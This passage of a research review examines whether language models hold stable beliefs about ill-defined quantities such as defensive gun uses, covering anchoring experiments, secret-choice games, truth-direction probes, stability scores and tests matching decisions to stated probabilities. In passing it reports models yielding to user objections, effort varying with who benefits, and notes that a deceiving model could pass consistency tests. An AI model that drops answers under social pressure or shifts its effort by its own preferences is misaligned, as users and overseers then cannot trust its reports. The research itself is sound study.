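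The invented quantities are useful as a control. A researcher could ask about defensive gun uses and, in the same format, about the yearly number of harbour disputes in a country that doesn't exist. If the anchoring index is close to 1 for both, the model's figure for gun uses has no more basis than its figure for harbour disputes. If the index for gun uses is much lower, something in the model limits the anchor's effect. That could be a memorised "2.5 million", so a low index is evidence that the model didn't make up its figure when asked, but not that it had estimated one.

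A high index is ambiguous for a different reason when the quantity is ill-defined. A user who asks whether there were more or fewer than 2.1 million defensive gun uses hints that brandishing a gun counts, since hardly anyone who counts only shootings would suggest a figure that high. The model may move its answer towards the anchor because it has adopted this broader definition. To prevent this, the researcher can state the definition in the prompt and make it obvious that the anchor is random.

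*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presents the same anchors once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable reference source. A sensible estimator should ignore the generator, but may reasonably follow the source if it doesn't already know the answer. The anchoring index is the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor, and the paper takes the logarithm of every number first, which suits quantities whose estimates differ by large factors. Suppose a model's estimate rises from 100,000 to 200,000 as the anchor rises from 50,000 to 5 million. The ordinary index is 0.02, which suggests the anchor had almost no effect, but the logarithmic index is 0.15. The paper sets its anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. That isn't possible for an ill-defined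 quantity, but a researcher could use the model's estimate without an anchor in place of the true value.

Any single anchoring index is suspect because the result depends on how the researcher measures it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured anchoring in 2,430 ways by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchors, three ways of presenting them, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1. By choosing among these combinations, a researcher could report that models anchor as people do or that they don't anchor at all. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their plans before they collect data. A control with invented quantities also helps somewhat, because the same choices then affect both sides of the comparison.

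### Confidence and resistance

A model's resistance to an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong and give way when they are accurate but unsure. In the newer study, four models of 7 to 8 billion weights answered 100 questions by choosing among nine numbers. Each prompt opened with a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a number, and the control prompt had a row of Xs in its place. Low numbers shifted all four models' probabilities toward lower answers and high numbers shifted them toward higher ones, even though the slot machine's number was not evidence about the answer.

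A confident mistake that resists anchors can still count as a belief, because people hold false beliefs firmly too. But a model's confidence can come from the conversation itself. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models answered a question, received advice from another model and then answered again. When a model could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer rose by an extra 0.21. When models couldn't see their first answer and the advice contradicted it, they changed their minds in up to 85 percent of cases. Showing an anchor after the model has written "400,000" therefore tests something different from showing it first, so the researcher should show the anchor at the start of a new conversation.

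### Choices that a model does not keep

Someone playing twenty questions picks an object and remembers it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99 and told it to choose one secretly, while a second model asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen, so that the question didn't affect the original game.

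GPT-4o's choice changed on 43 percent of turns, and at least once in every game. A second model checked the dialogues for contradictions and found none in GPT-4o's. When the ten options were things such as animals rather than numbers, the choice still changed on 23 percent of turns. Luo and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the changes. It is more likely that GPT-4o had not recorded its choice anywhere and worked out each answer from the visible conversation, which would fit any number consistent with its earlier replies. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model that can keep private notes between turns could record the number.

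A model can fail to keep a secret choice and still have beliefs. If it loses track of an arbitrary choice such as 37, it has no way to recover it, because nothing makes 37 a better choice than 52. It can recover the capital of France at every turn because its weights contain the answer. An estimate of defensive gun uses could resemble either case, and a variant of the game would help to show which. The researcher would tell the model to settle on an estimate under a stated definition without revealing it, talk with it about other things, and then ask for the figure in separate copies of the conversation. If the copies gave roughly the same figure, the model would probably be working it out each time from something stored. If the figure varied as GPT-4o's numbers did, the model's answer may stay steady in an ordinary conversation only because its earlier answer is in the visible text.

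Visible answers have their own effects. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had the small model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one continuous text, and calculated its probability for each option before each answer. A person with settled credences learns nothing about the question by hearing herself answer it. Her probabilities θ after n answers should therefore equal the average of what she expects them to be k answers later:

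E[θ_(n+k) | the first n answers] = θ_n

The model broke this rule at first, as its average probabilities drifted for about five answers before levelling off. The drift largely disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues suggest that a run of answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but the probabilities would also level off if the model were copying its first few answers, so the later stability is weak evidence about what the model held at the start.

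Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in LLMs*, studied how models' confidence changes over repeated turns and found the largest effects on open-ended questions and almost none on factual ones. A question about an ill-defined quantity looks factual because it asks for a number, but models may respond to it more as they do to an open-ended question.

### Support from neighbouring answers

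If a figure rests on something the model knows, the model should also be able to answer questions about related facts. Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a score. Their work on misleading context showed that a model can give the same answer thirty times and still be easily swayed from it. In one of their examples, a model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, then switched to Jacob Palis when other agents agreed on Palis. A model that knew more about Viana's career would have had more reason to keep its answer.

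Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts and attached about eight neighbouring facts to each. If a model answers the main question correctly with frequency c, and its m neighbours with frequencies c_1 to c_m, the score is

c × (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m)^(1/m)

A model that always gets the main fact right, and gets three neighbouring facts right 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time, scores 1 × (0.36)^(1/3), or about 0.71. In every model tested, facts with higher scores held up better under pressure from simulated peers. One of these models reasons before answering, and it lost half as much accuracy on the highest-scoring facts as on the lowest-scoring ones.

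The score requires correct answers to compare with, and there is none for the total number of defensive gun uses. Many related questions do have correct answers, such as how many households own a gun and whom the government survey asks about self-defence. A model that can't answer any of these has little basis for an estimate. But a model can also answer them all correctly and still repeat 2.5 million without using those facts.

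### Beliefs formed on the spot

A person can form a belief when asked a question. Someone who has never wondered whether Canada has more dentists than astronauts will say yes at once. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes a belief that a person already has from a readiness to form one, and she may have had only the readiness before she was asked. Either way, she now believes it, and for good reasons. Similarly, a model that works out how many people used a gun against a burglar last year could believe its answer for good reasons, even if the figure was not in its weights.

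Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar distinction about the human ratings that developers use in post-training. A non-attitude contains no information about what the rater values, while a preference constructed when asked contains some. They separate the two partly by whether the material gives a rater anything to base a preference on. Wildly different ratings of a routine greeting suggest a non-attitude, whereas a rater who prefers one answer to another in 75 percent of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. These differences affect what models learn. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

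For numbers, what separates reasoning from invention is how the answer depends on evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model estimates that a million burglaries a year happen while someone is at home, that the resident can reach a gun in 30 percent of them, and that a tenth of those residents use it:

1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 30,000

If a reliable source then tells the model that there are only half as many such burglaries, its estimate should fall to 15,000, but the estimate should not change if a slot machine stops on 15,000. There is no reason to expect an invented number to follow this pattern.

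A model can pick 30,000 first and then find factors that multiply to it, so its written working is not enough to establish that it calculated the total. Repeating the question in new conversations helps detect this. If the factors vary but the total is always 30,000, the total probably came first. A genuine calculation can also start from invented inputs. If the 30 percent figure shifts with the anchor in the prompt, the total is no better supported than that figure.

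With an ill-defined quantity, the model also has to choose a definition, and evidence about incidents can't determine which one to use. If it chooses the narrow definition only because the user's last message mentioned crime victims, and then reasons correctly to 90,000, it may have formed a belief about the narrow count on the spot. But the size of the figure still depends partly on how the user happened to word the message, much as the students' offers depended on their social security numbers.

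## What would a stable internal representation show?

In the guessing game, GPT-4o's answers looked just as they would have if it had stored a number. A model's answers about defensive gun uses could mislead in the same way. Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can look there for a stored estimate, or at least for a sign that the model treats "there were more than one million defensive gun uses" as true. The sign should also persist when the wording or context changes, because a state that disappears when someone rephrases the sentence is a poor candidate for a belief.

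### Training a probe to read truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure for training a probe. A researcher collects statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and labels them 1 or 0. She feeds each statement to the model and records the hidden state for the last word at one of the later layers. She uses the last word because information in these models flows only forwards, so in "The earth is round" only the hidden state for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. She then trains the probe, using only the hidden states as input, to give a number near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones.

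The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, instead of several thousand. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and b is 0, the total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6, and p is 0.83. If the statement is true, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise p. After training on thousands of statements, the weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, which researchers call a truth direction. For a new statement, they measure how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

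Levinstein and Herrmann trained slightly more complex probes on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, using statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. They then tested the probes on scientific facts left out of the training, and the probes classified 81 to 83 percent correctly. When they negated some of the facts, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is below chance. If a probe ignored the word "not", it would be right about a negation only when it had been wrong about the original, or about 18 percent of the time. These probes did only somewhat better. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training, but the probes still got only 53 to 60 percent of the negated facts right. Evidently they had learned to detect something that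 goes along with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not reliably elsewhere.

Later probes largely fixed this problem. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler separated a general truth direction from a second direction that reverses when a sentence contains a negation, and their probe told simple true and false statements apart with 94 percent accuracy. Researchers now have standard ways to check whether two probes have found the same thing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures the angle between the two probes' directions and tests how well a probe trained on one task ranks true statements above false ones on another.

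### True, false and neither

A probe with two outcomes has to class every statement as true or false, even when the model has never encountered its subject. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third outcome, "neither". It uses simple statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean, along with statements about invented things that a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

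Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, one each to pick out true, false and invented statements from the rest. They converted the three scores into probabilities with an exponential formula like the one language models use for tokens. Their method also uses every word instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is not true or false until "Latvia".

In 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-outcome probes often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence. A three-outcome probe made fewer such mistakes and generalized better across subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a statement can score low on both.

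Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also checked whether the models use the information the probe detects. They shifted the hidden state along the "true" direction just before the word that completes the statement, then measured how much the probability of the correct word changed compared with that of a random word. The difference was nearly three times as large as with a simple two-outcome probe.

If the probe labeled both "there were more than one million defensive gun uses" and its negation "neither", the result would resemble the low credence in each that Field recommends for indeterminate claims. But the probe learned "neither" from statements with invented names, so the label might only mean that the subject is unfamiliar to the model. The criminologist with the film, by contrast, knows every relevant fact and still can't say yes or no. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that two-outcome probes handle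 contested and underspecified claims badly, but they did not train or test their own probe on any such claims. They also say that the invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for ambiguous facts.

### A large gap between answers and readings

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the three-outcome probe to study stability. Their method, P-StaT, counts made-up statements as true and checks whether real truths are still classified as true. They tested 21 models on statements about cities, medicines and words, and made the change in two ways.

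In the prompted test, they put 100 of the added statements in front of a question about a real truth, and asked whether it was true, false or neither. In the probe test, they left the model's input alone, relabelled the added statements as true and trained the probe again. In both tests the retraction rate is

(true statements that lose the verdict "true") / (true statements that had it at the start)

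When the added statements were about invented things, the median retraction rate in the prompted test was 0.51 or 0.53 for cities and 0.49 or 0.67 for words, depending on how the researchers generated the names. Familiar fictions, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean, had less effect, with rates of 0.27 for cities and 0.34 for words. In the probe test, the rates were below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words.

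The experiment can't show that the models kept their beliefs and merely gave different answers, because the model never read the added statements in the probe test. Its hidden states for "Surat is in India" were the same before and after the statements were added, and only the probe's boundary moved. The low rates therefore show that a probe can group real truths with invented statements without losing many of the truths. This describes how the hidden states are arranged, but it is little evidence of whether they would persist in a new context.

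The prompted test is also ambiguous. After a hundred assertions about cities that don't exist, a sensible reader might suspect that the question is part of a game with its own rules, and answer "neither" without changing her mind about India. A better comparison would apply the original probe to the model's hidden states after it has read the hundred statements. If the probe still classified the claim about India as "true" while the answer changed to "neither", the context would have changed the model's answer but not its internal representation of whether the claim is true. If both changed, that representation would be no more stable than the answer.

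Dies and colleagues also looked at which true statements the models retracted. Some recurring themes involve unclear meaning more than missing knowledge. Twelve of the 21 models retracted borderline statements such as "a violin is a string", which is true if "string" means an instrument in the string section but not if it means a piece of wire. Ten retracted statements with ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. But 15 retracted statements with rare words such as "ptomaine", so unfamiliarity matters at least as much as unclear meaning. The analysis was exploratory, with another language model proposing the themes before the researchers reviewed them. If the pattern holds, claims about ill-defined quantities should be among the less stable ones, though Dies and colleagues leave disputed claims for later work.

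### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb treats stability as part of belief. On a simpler view, the Lockean thesis, someone believes a claim when her credence in it is above some threshold. Leitgeb adds that her credence must stay above the threshold when she supposes any other claim that she doesn't disbelieve. Suppose someone thinks it will probably be dry tomorrow, but wouldn't think so on the supposition that the forecast has changed. If she doesn't disbelieve that the forecast has changed, then on his view she has a high credence that tomorrow will be dry but doesn't believe it.

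In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this requirement into a score. Let X be all the claims that a model does not reject, which includes those on which it suspends judgement, and let t be the threshold. The stability of a believed claim P is

γ(P) = (number of other claims x in X for which Pr(P|x) > t) / (number of other claims in X)

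Leitgeb's requirement is that γ equal 1.

For example, suppose a user asks about defensive gun uses without giving a definition. The model gives a credence of 0.6 to the user meaning the broad definition and 0.4 to the user meaning the narrow one. It is certain that the broad count is above 200,000 and gives a credence of 0.5 to the narrow count being above that figure. Its credence that the count the user means is above 200,000 is then

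0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Suppose the model also has a credence of 0.8 that the count fell last year, whichever definition the user means and whatever the total was. If the threshold for belief is 0.7, the model believes both claims. It rejects neither definition, because to reject one, it would need a credence above 0.7 that the user does not mean that definition.

| Supposition | Credence in "above 200,000" | Credence in "fell last year" |
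|---|---|---|
| The user means the broad definition | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The user means the narrow definition | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The other claim is true | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stability (γ) | 2/3 | 1 |

The model is equally confident in the two claims, but only the claim about the trend meets Leitgeb's requirement. The model's credence in "above 200,000" should change when the user specifies what they are counting, so the lower score for the total is not a fault in the model. A good representation of an ill-defined quantity would change with the definition and stay stable under irrelevant changes. A single average over all suppositions does not distinguish sensitivity to the definition from sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

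To estimate Pr(P|x), Dies and colleagues give the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and classify them with a three-outcome probe trained on such sentences. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any statement it classifies as true. With three outcomes, that threshold can be as low as about one third, so a claim can pass their test with much less support than Leitgeb had in mind.

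They tested 12 models, the largest with 72 billion weights, on the same three subjects. Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Confidence in a claim accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same claims also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, but some of that agreement could come from using the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

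Dies and colleagues also compared the scores with behaviour. They paired claims that a model believed with about equal confidence but that differed in stability, asked the model whether each was true, and had a simulated user object three times. Support for the initial answer changed more for the less stable claim in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically 1 to 3 percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero. The measure is therefore somewhat related to behaviour, but too weakly to predict whether a model will keep a particular answer when a user objects.

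The scores are also hard to interpret as evidence about belief. Most of the pairs presumably join unrelated facts, as in "Given that Surat is in India, Mâcon is in France". Learning the first fact wouldn't change a reasonable believer's credence in the second, so a score of 0.71 may largely measure how easily irrelevant text changes the measurement. Dies and colleagues found that another way of estimating Pr(P|x) gave similar rankings but much higher scores, close to 1, and they advise against comparing absolute scores across methods.

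### What else hidden states contain

There is now fairly good evidence that language models have belief-like states about plain facts. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against the four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. They trained probes on hidden states and on single attention heads, the small components in each layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In large models, the probes were accurate, and shifting the models' internal numbers along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did next. The probes' readings were moderately coherent. When the training data covered varied subjects, the probes also found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, which suggests that a whole layer's hidden state may mix a clear signal with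 a lot of other information.

Hidden states also contain information about quantities, including some for which models' written answers are poor. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the hidden state at the last word, trained a linear formula to predict the true figure from it, and tested the formula on counties in states left out of training. For population and unemployment, the models' written answers were about as good as the formula or better. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the formula was much better at ranking the counties, and the written answers clustered on a few values. A few dozen known figures were often enough to train the formula.

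A model that reasoned through each question was not consistently more accurate than the ordinary version, though it typically wrote 1,767 tokens compared with 8. The formula was more accurate than both on most statistics. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had at most 70 billion weights, so the formula's advantage may be smaller over current models.

These findings don't show that a model believes one figure for overdue mortgages and writes another. In an analogy from Levinstein and Herrmann, a man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing whatever the uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own beliefs. Similarly, the formula may combine what a model has stored about a county's wealth and location into an estimate that the model never makes.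 This explanation fits the data on American companies, where a prompt containing little more than a company's name worked as well on most variables as one that named the statistic.

The formula also depends heavily on having true figures to learn from. When Buckmann and colleagues trained it on other statistics and applied it to a new one, it usually did worse than the model's written answers. When they added those written answers to the training data as rough labels for the new statistic, the formula beat them by about 7 percentage points on average. This method needs true figures only for the other statistics, so a researcher could try it on defensive gun uses in each county. But the rough labels would carry over whatever definition the model happened to use when it wrote them.

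### The label problem

Every probe described so far was trained on statements or figures that were already settled. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can train and test probes only on sentences whose truth they know, but want to use them on other sentences. They give "France is hexagonal" and a claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment as examples of sentences that nobody can label with confidence. Using a probe on "there were more than one million defensive gun uses" therefore means extrapolating from capital cities and chemical elements to a kind of claim that the training had to leave out.

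A probe could go wrong there even if it made no mistakes in testing, because it learns to predict the label. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is both true and widely believed, so a probe that detected what people commonly say would pass the same tests as one that detected truth. The two probes would give different results only where common opinion is mistaken or the matter is unsettled.

Stability doesn't show whether a probe is detecting what the model believes or what it represents as common opinion. If a model firmly represents 2.5 million as the usual figure, a probe for common opinion would classify "more than one million" as true regardless of how the claim was phrased or how much irrelevant text came before it.

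For numbers, the choice of labels can determine the result. Suppose a researcher had estimates for 50 counties from both the government's victimization survey and a private survey like Kleck and Gertz's. She could train one formula on each set of estimates, using the same hidden states from the same model. For the remaining counties, the formula trained on the government survey would give lower figures than the one trained on the private survey. Both might accurately predict what their surveys would find, but neither would show which figure, if any, the model believed.

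Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels in 2022. Their method takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains the probe to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The first part of the formula penalises probabilities for a sentence and its negation that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near one half. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on scientific facts and companies, the probes satisfied both parts almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time, where 50 is the lowest possible score. In most cases they had learned which sentence contained "not". Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy above 80 percent for several other models and kinds of text, so the method doesn't always fail. But a probe can satisfy the formula equally well by tracking whether most people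 believe a sentence, since that is also either so or not so.

Better training data can rule out some rival explanations of what a probe detects. A researcher could include popular misconceptions that the model has had every chance to learn are false, so that a probe for popular opinion would do badly. Ruling out a probe for expert opinion is harder because researchers get their labels from experts. For an ill-defined quantity, researchers could also apply the probe to a conditional that states the definition, but nobody knows whether that conditional is true, so the probe's reading is still an extrapolation from its training data.

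### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that choosing different training data would not solve these problems. They draw on Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A builder may accept that a job will cost $50,000 when she prepares a quotation, so as not to lose money, and accept a lower figure when chatting to a friend, without believing either. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief should vary only with the evidence. A probe trained on labelled sentences can't distinguish the two, because both would influence what the model writes and both would be roughly coherent. Friedman and Duede propose distinguishing them by changing the stakes and the evidence separately and observing what the system does.

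Friedman and Duede add that a probe can find only the concepts that a researcher thinks to look for. Results from the Othello model differ greatly depending on whether the probe looks for black and white squares or for squares belonging to the player whose turn it is. They compare this to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would never reveal that birds fly. They want researchers to test models across many conversations, tasks and tools, and to use tests that a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the state in question. They see some value in work on hidden states, but deny that it provides the largest part of the answer.

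This is a good argument against relying on a probe alone, but behaviour also has limits, which led Herrmann and Levinstein to look inside models. Coding agents now provide more behaviour to study, but further observation won't resolve some of the ambiguity in it. A model that drops its estimate when a user objects may have lost confidence in the estimate or may only be giving way to the user, and its next answer will often fit both explanations. Researchers can read a hidden state at any point in a conversation, so they can apply a probe before and after the objection while varying the stakes and the evidence as Friedman and Duede recommend.

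For a claim such as "Surat is in India", such an experiment could show that a model still holds a belief it has stopped asserting, because researchers have used thousands of similar statements to establish what the probe measures. For "there were more than one million defensive gun uses", a reading that stayed high would show that something inside the model had persisted, but not whether it was an estimate of incidents or a record of what people say. To find out, a researcher would have to shift the hidden state and see whether the model changed its other estimates of incidents, its account of what the surveys found, or both.

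## Does a number count as believed if it guides choices?

Suppose a model puts defensive gun uses at 400,000 a year and advises a legislator to vote against a gun restriction. The figure made no difference if the model would have given the same advice at 40,000 or 4 million, but if the advice would have changed, the figure plays at least part of the role a belief would in the advice. Economists who want to know what people believe often look for this connection by giving them something to gain or lose.

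### Paying for honest answers

A bet reveals what someone believes only to an observer who knows what she wants. Under the scoring rule based on the Brier score, a person who wants only money does best by announcing her real credence p. Suppose she also likes to sound confident, and that announcing x is worth an extra 0.2x dollars to her. Leaving out the terms that don't depend on x, she now maximises

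0.2x − (x − p)²

which is largest at x = p + 0.1. She announces 0.7 when her credence is 0.6, and a researcher who doesn't know about her taste for confidence will record the wrong belief.

People's preferences can distort experiments that measure their beliefs. In one method, people state the probability that they will do well at a task, and then receive either a bet on their own performance or a lottery whose chance of winning is drawn at random. The higher the probability they state, the more likely they are to receive the bet on themselves. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found that people stated probabilities 18 percent higher than their true beliefs because they valued control over the result.

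Explaining the payments can also make people less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied a rule that pays participants in chances of winning a prize, so that their attitude to risk shouldn't matter. When participants had full information about the incentives, the error rate exceeded 40 percent, and only 15 percent consistently told the truth. They were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

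It is unclear what would count as paying a language model. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on their scores on difficult benchmarks.

A researcher might do better by offering an outcome that the model itself has chosen. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried this with seven models. Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. The choices were consistent enough that a single ranking of outcomes predicted 94 percent of those the researchers had held back. Each model then did writing tasks in a competition and was promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2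 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, so the tasks left room for improvement.

The experiment removes the usual reason for expecting payment to make a model's reports more honest. It doesn't rule out that effect, since writing a better essay is different from stating a probability.

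The UK AI Security Institute also found that preferences affected some behaviours but not others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured how five frontier models ranked entities that might receive donations. Two methods of asking gave nearly the same ranking (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The models' advice to users about where to donate followed the ranking even more closely (0.94 to 0.98), and the models refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low.

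Their preferences affected their performance on other tasks much less. When right answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models did better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, although they could have missed a small one. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence at such a task depended on who would receive the donation.

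These studies concern preferences, but they also affect how to test beliefs. "Which of these should I give to?" is nearly the same question as "Which of these do you prefer?", so agreement between the answers is little evidence that the preference guides other choices. Similarly, advice that repeats a model's estimate is weaker evidence that the estimate guides its choices than a decision that fits the estimate and was made without anyone asking for it.

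A researcher also can't assume that a model's preferences measured in one setting will hold in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models appeared to give more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard tests of preference than in strategic games.

### A test that leaves the preferences open

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues developed tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences. They give a model a patient's details and ask how likely the patient is to have a certain disease. They give it the same details in a separate conversation and ask for a decision, because a model that could see its stated probability might choose an action to match. The researchers also know whether each patient had the disease.

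They assume only that the model is roughly rational, meaning that it leans towards actions with a higher expected value but may choose partly at random or out of habit. Formally, a model with belief P gives its possible actions the probabilities q_a that maximise

Σ_a q_a Σ_θ P(θ) u(a, θ) − C(q)

Here θ is the true state, such as ill or well, and u(a, θ) is the value to the model of taking action a in that state. C is a penalty that discourages the model from always taking the same action. The researchers don't need to know u or C, but they require that u not depend on the patient's details, because otherwise they could explain any behaviour without mentioning belief. For example, they could say that the model diagnoses heart disease in people over 50 just because u is higher for that diagnosis in that age group.

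If the stated probability really is the belief behind the decision, then once we know that probability, the action should carry no further information about the true state:

a ⊥ θ | P

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent probability of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 100 of the 200. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model used in its diagnoses, about 30 of the 100 diagnosed patients should have the disease, and so should about 30 of the other 100. If instead 45 of the diagnosed patients and only 15 of the others have it, the model's diagnoses reflected information about these patients that its stated probability left out.

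The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 100 of the 200 patients were ill, "30 percent" would be badly wrong, but the model would still pass if each group contained 50 of the ill patients.

A system that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass too, so Yamin and colleagues also require that choices move systematically with the stated belief. With two actions, the share of patients the model declares ill must move in only one direction as its stated probability rises. With more actions, they assign each action a number d_a = u(a, ill) − u(a, well), how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if well. The sum Σ_a q_a(p) · d_a must never fall as the stated probability p rises. Since nobody knows the model's values of d, a computer searches for values between 0 and 1 that make the sum rise as steadily as possible. The table shows an invented case.

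| Stated probability | Declares well (d = 0) | Defers (d = 0.5) | Declares ill (d = 1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

The sum rises by 0.4 at each step, and no other values of d would make its smallest rise larger, so this model scores 0.4. A negative score would mean that no preferences could make sense of the choices. However, the test allows any preferences, including a preference for being wrong, so a model that declared patients well more often as its stated probability of disease rose would also pass.

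Yamin and colleagues prove that behaviour meeting both conditions matches that of some roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief. Nobody can show more than this without looking inside the model or assuming something about its preferences. They describe meeting the conditions as closer to a failure to refute the belief than to a proof of it, since a sophisticated enough deceiver could also meet them.

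### How far decisions departed from stated probabilities

The experiments on heart disease and diabetes used real patient data, and those on fever and crying in children used statistical models built by a specialist. The language models could declare a patient ill or well, or defer. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases for each condition and five repetitions.

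Every model failed the first test in every condition. The researchers measured how much this mattered by predicting the true state from the stated probability alone, then adding the model's action and checking how far the prediction error fell. The table gives averages over the four conditions, along with the average score on the second test.

| Model | Fall in error from knowing the action | Score for moving with belief |
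|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error on the first figure includes zero. The medical condition mattered as much as the model. The average fall was 16.3 percent for heart disease and 2.1 percent for fever. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match real rates of disease did not remove the extra information in the decisions.

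On the second test, nine of the 16 combinations of model and condition had scores clearly above zero. Another six were compatible with no steady rise, and Llama's choices about fever clearly broke the rule. Yamin and colleagues also told the models that squared error would determine their score, the nearest thing to a scoring payment. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports about as much as asking twice did, but changed Llama's considerably more.

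The stated probabilities therefore captured the information behind the models' decisions imperfectly, though fairly well for the stronger models. Those models date from 2025, and Smolin and Wilder later found that the decisions of more capable models reflected little information that their stated probabilities left out.

### When there is no outcome to check

The first test requires knowing the true state of every case, so anyone applying it to the claim "there were more than one million defensive gun uses" must first replace the total with a defined quantity, such as the government survey's next estimate.

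The second test needs only the model's reports and choices. A researcher could describe 200 counties to the model and ask in one set of conversations how likely each is to have had more than 1,000 defensive gun uses last year. In another set, she could ask whether the county should pay for a course on using a gun safely in self-defence. How often the model recommends the course should change steadily as the stated probability rises.

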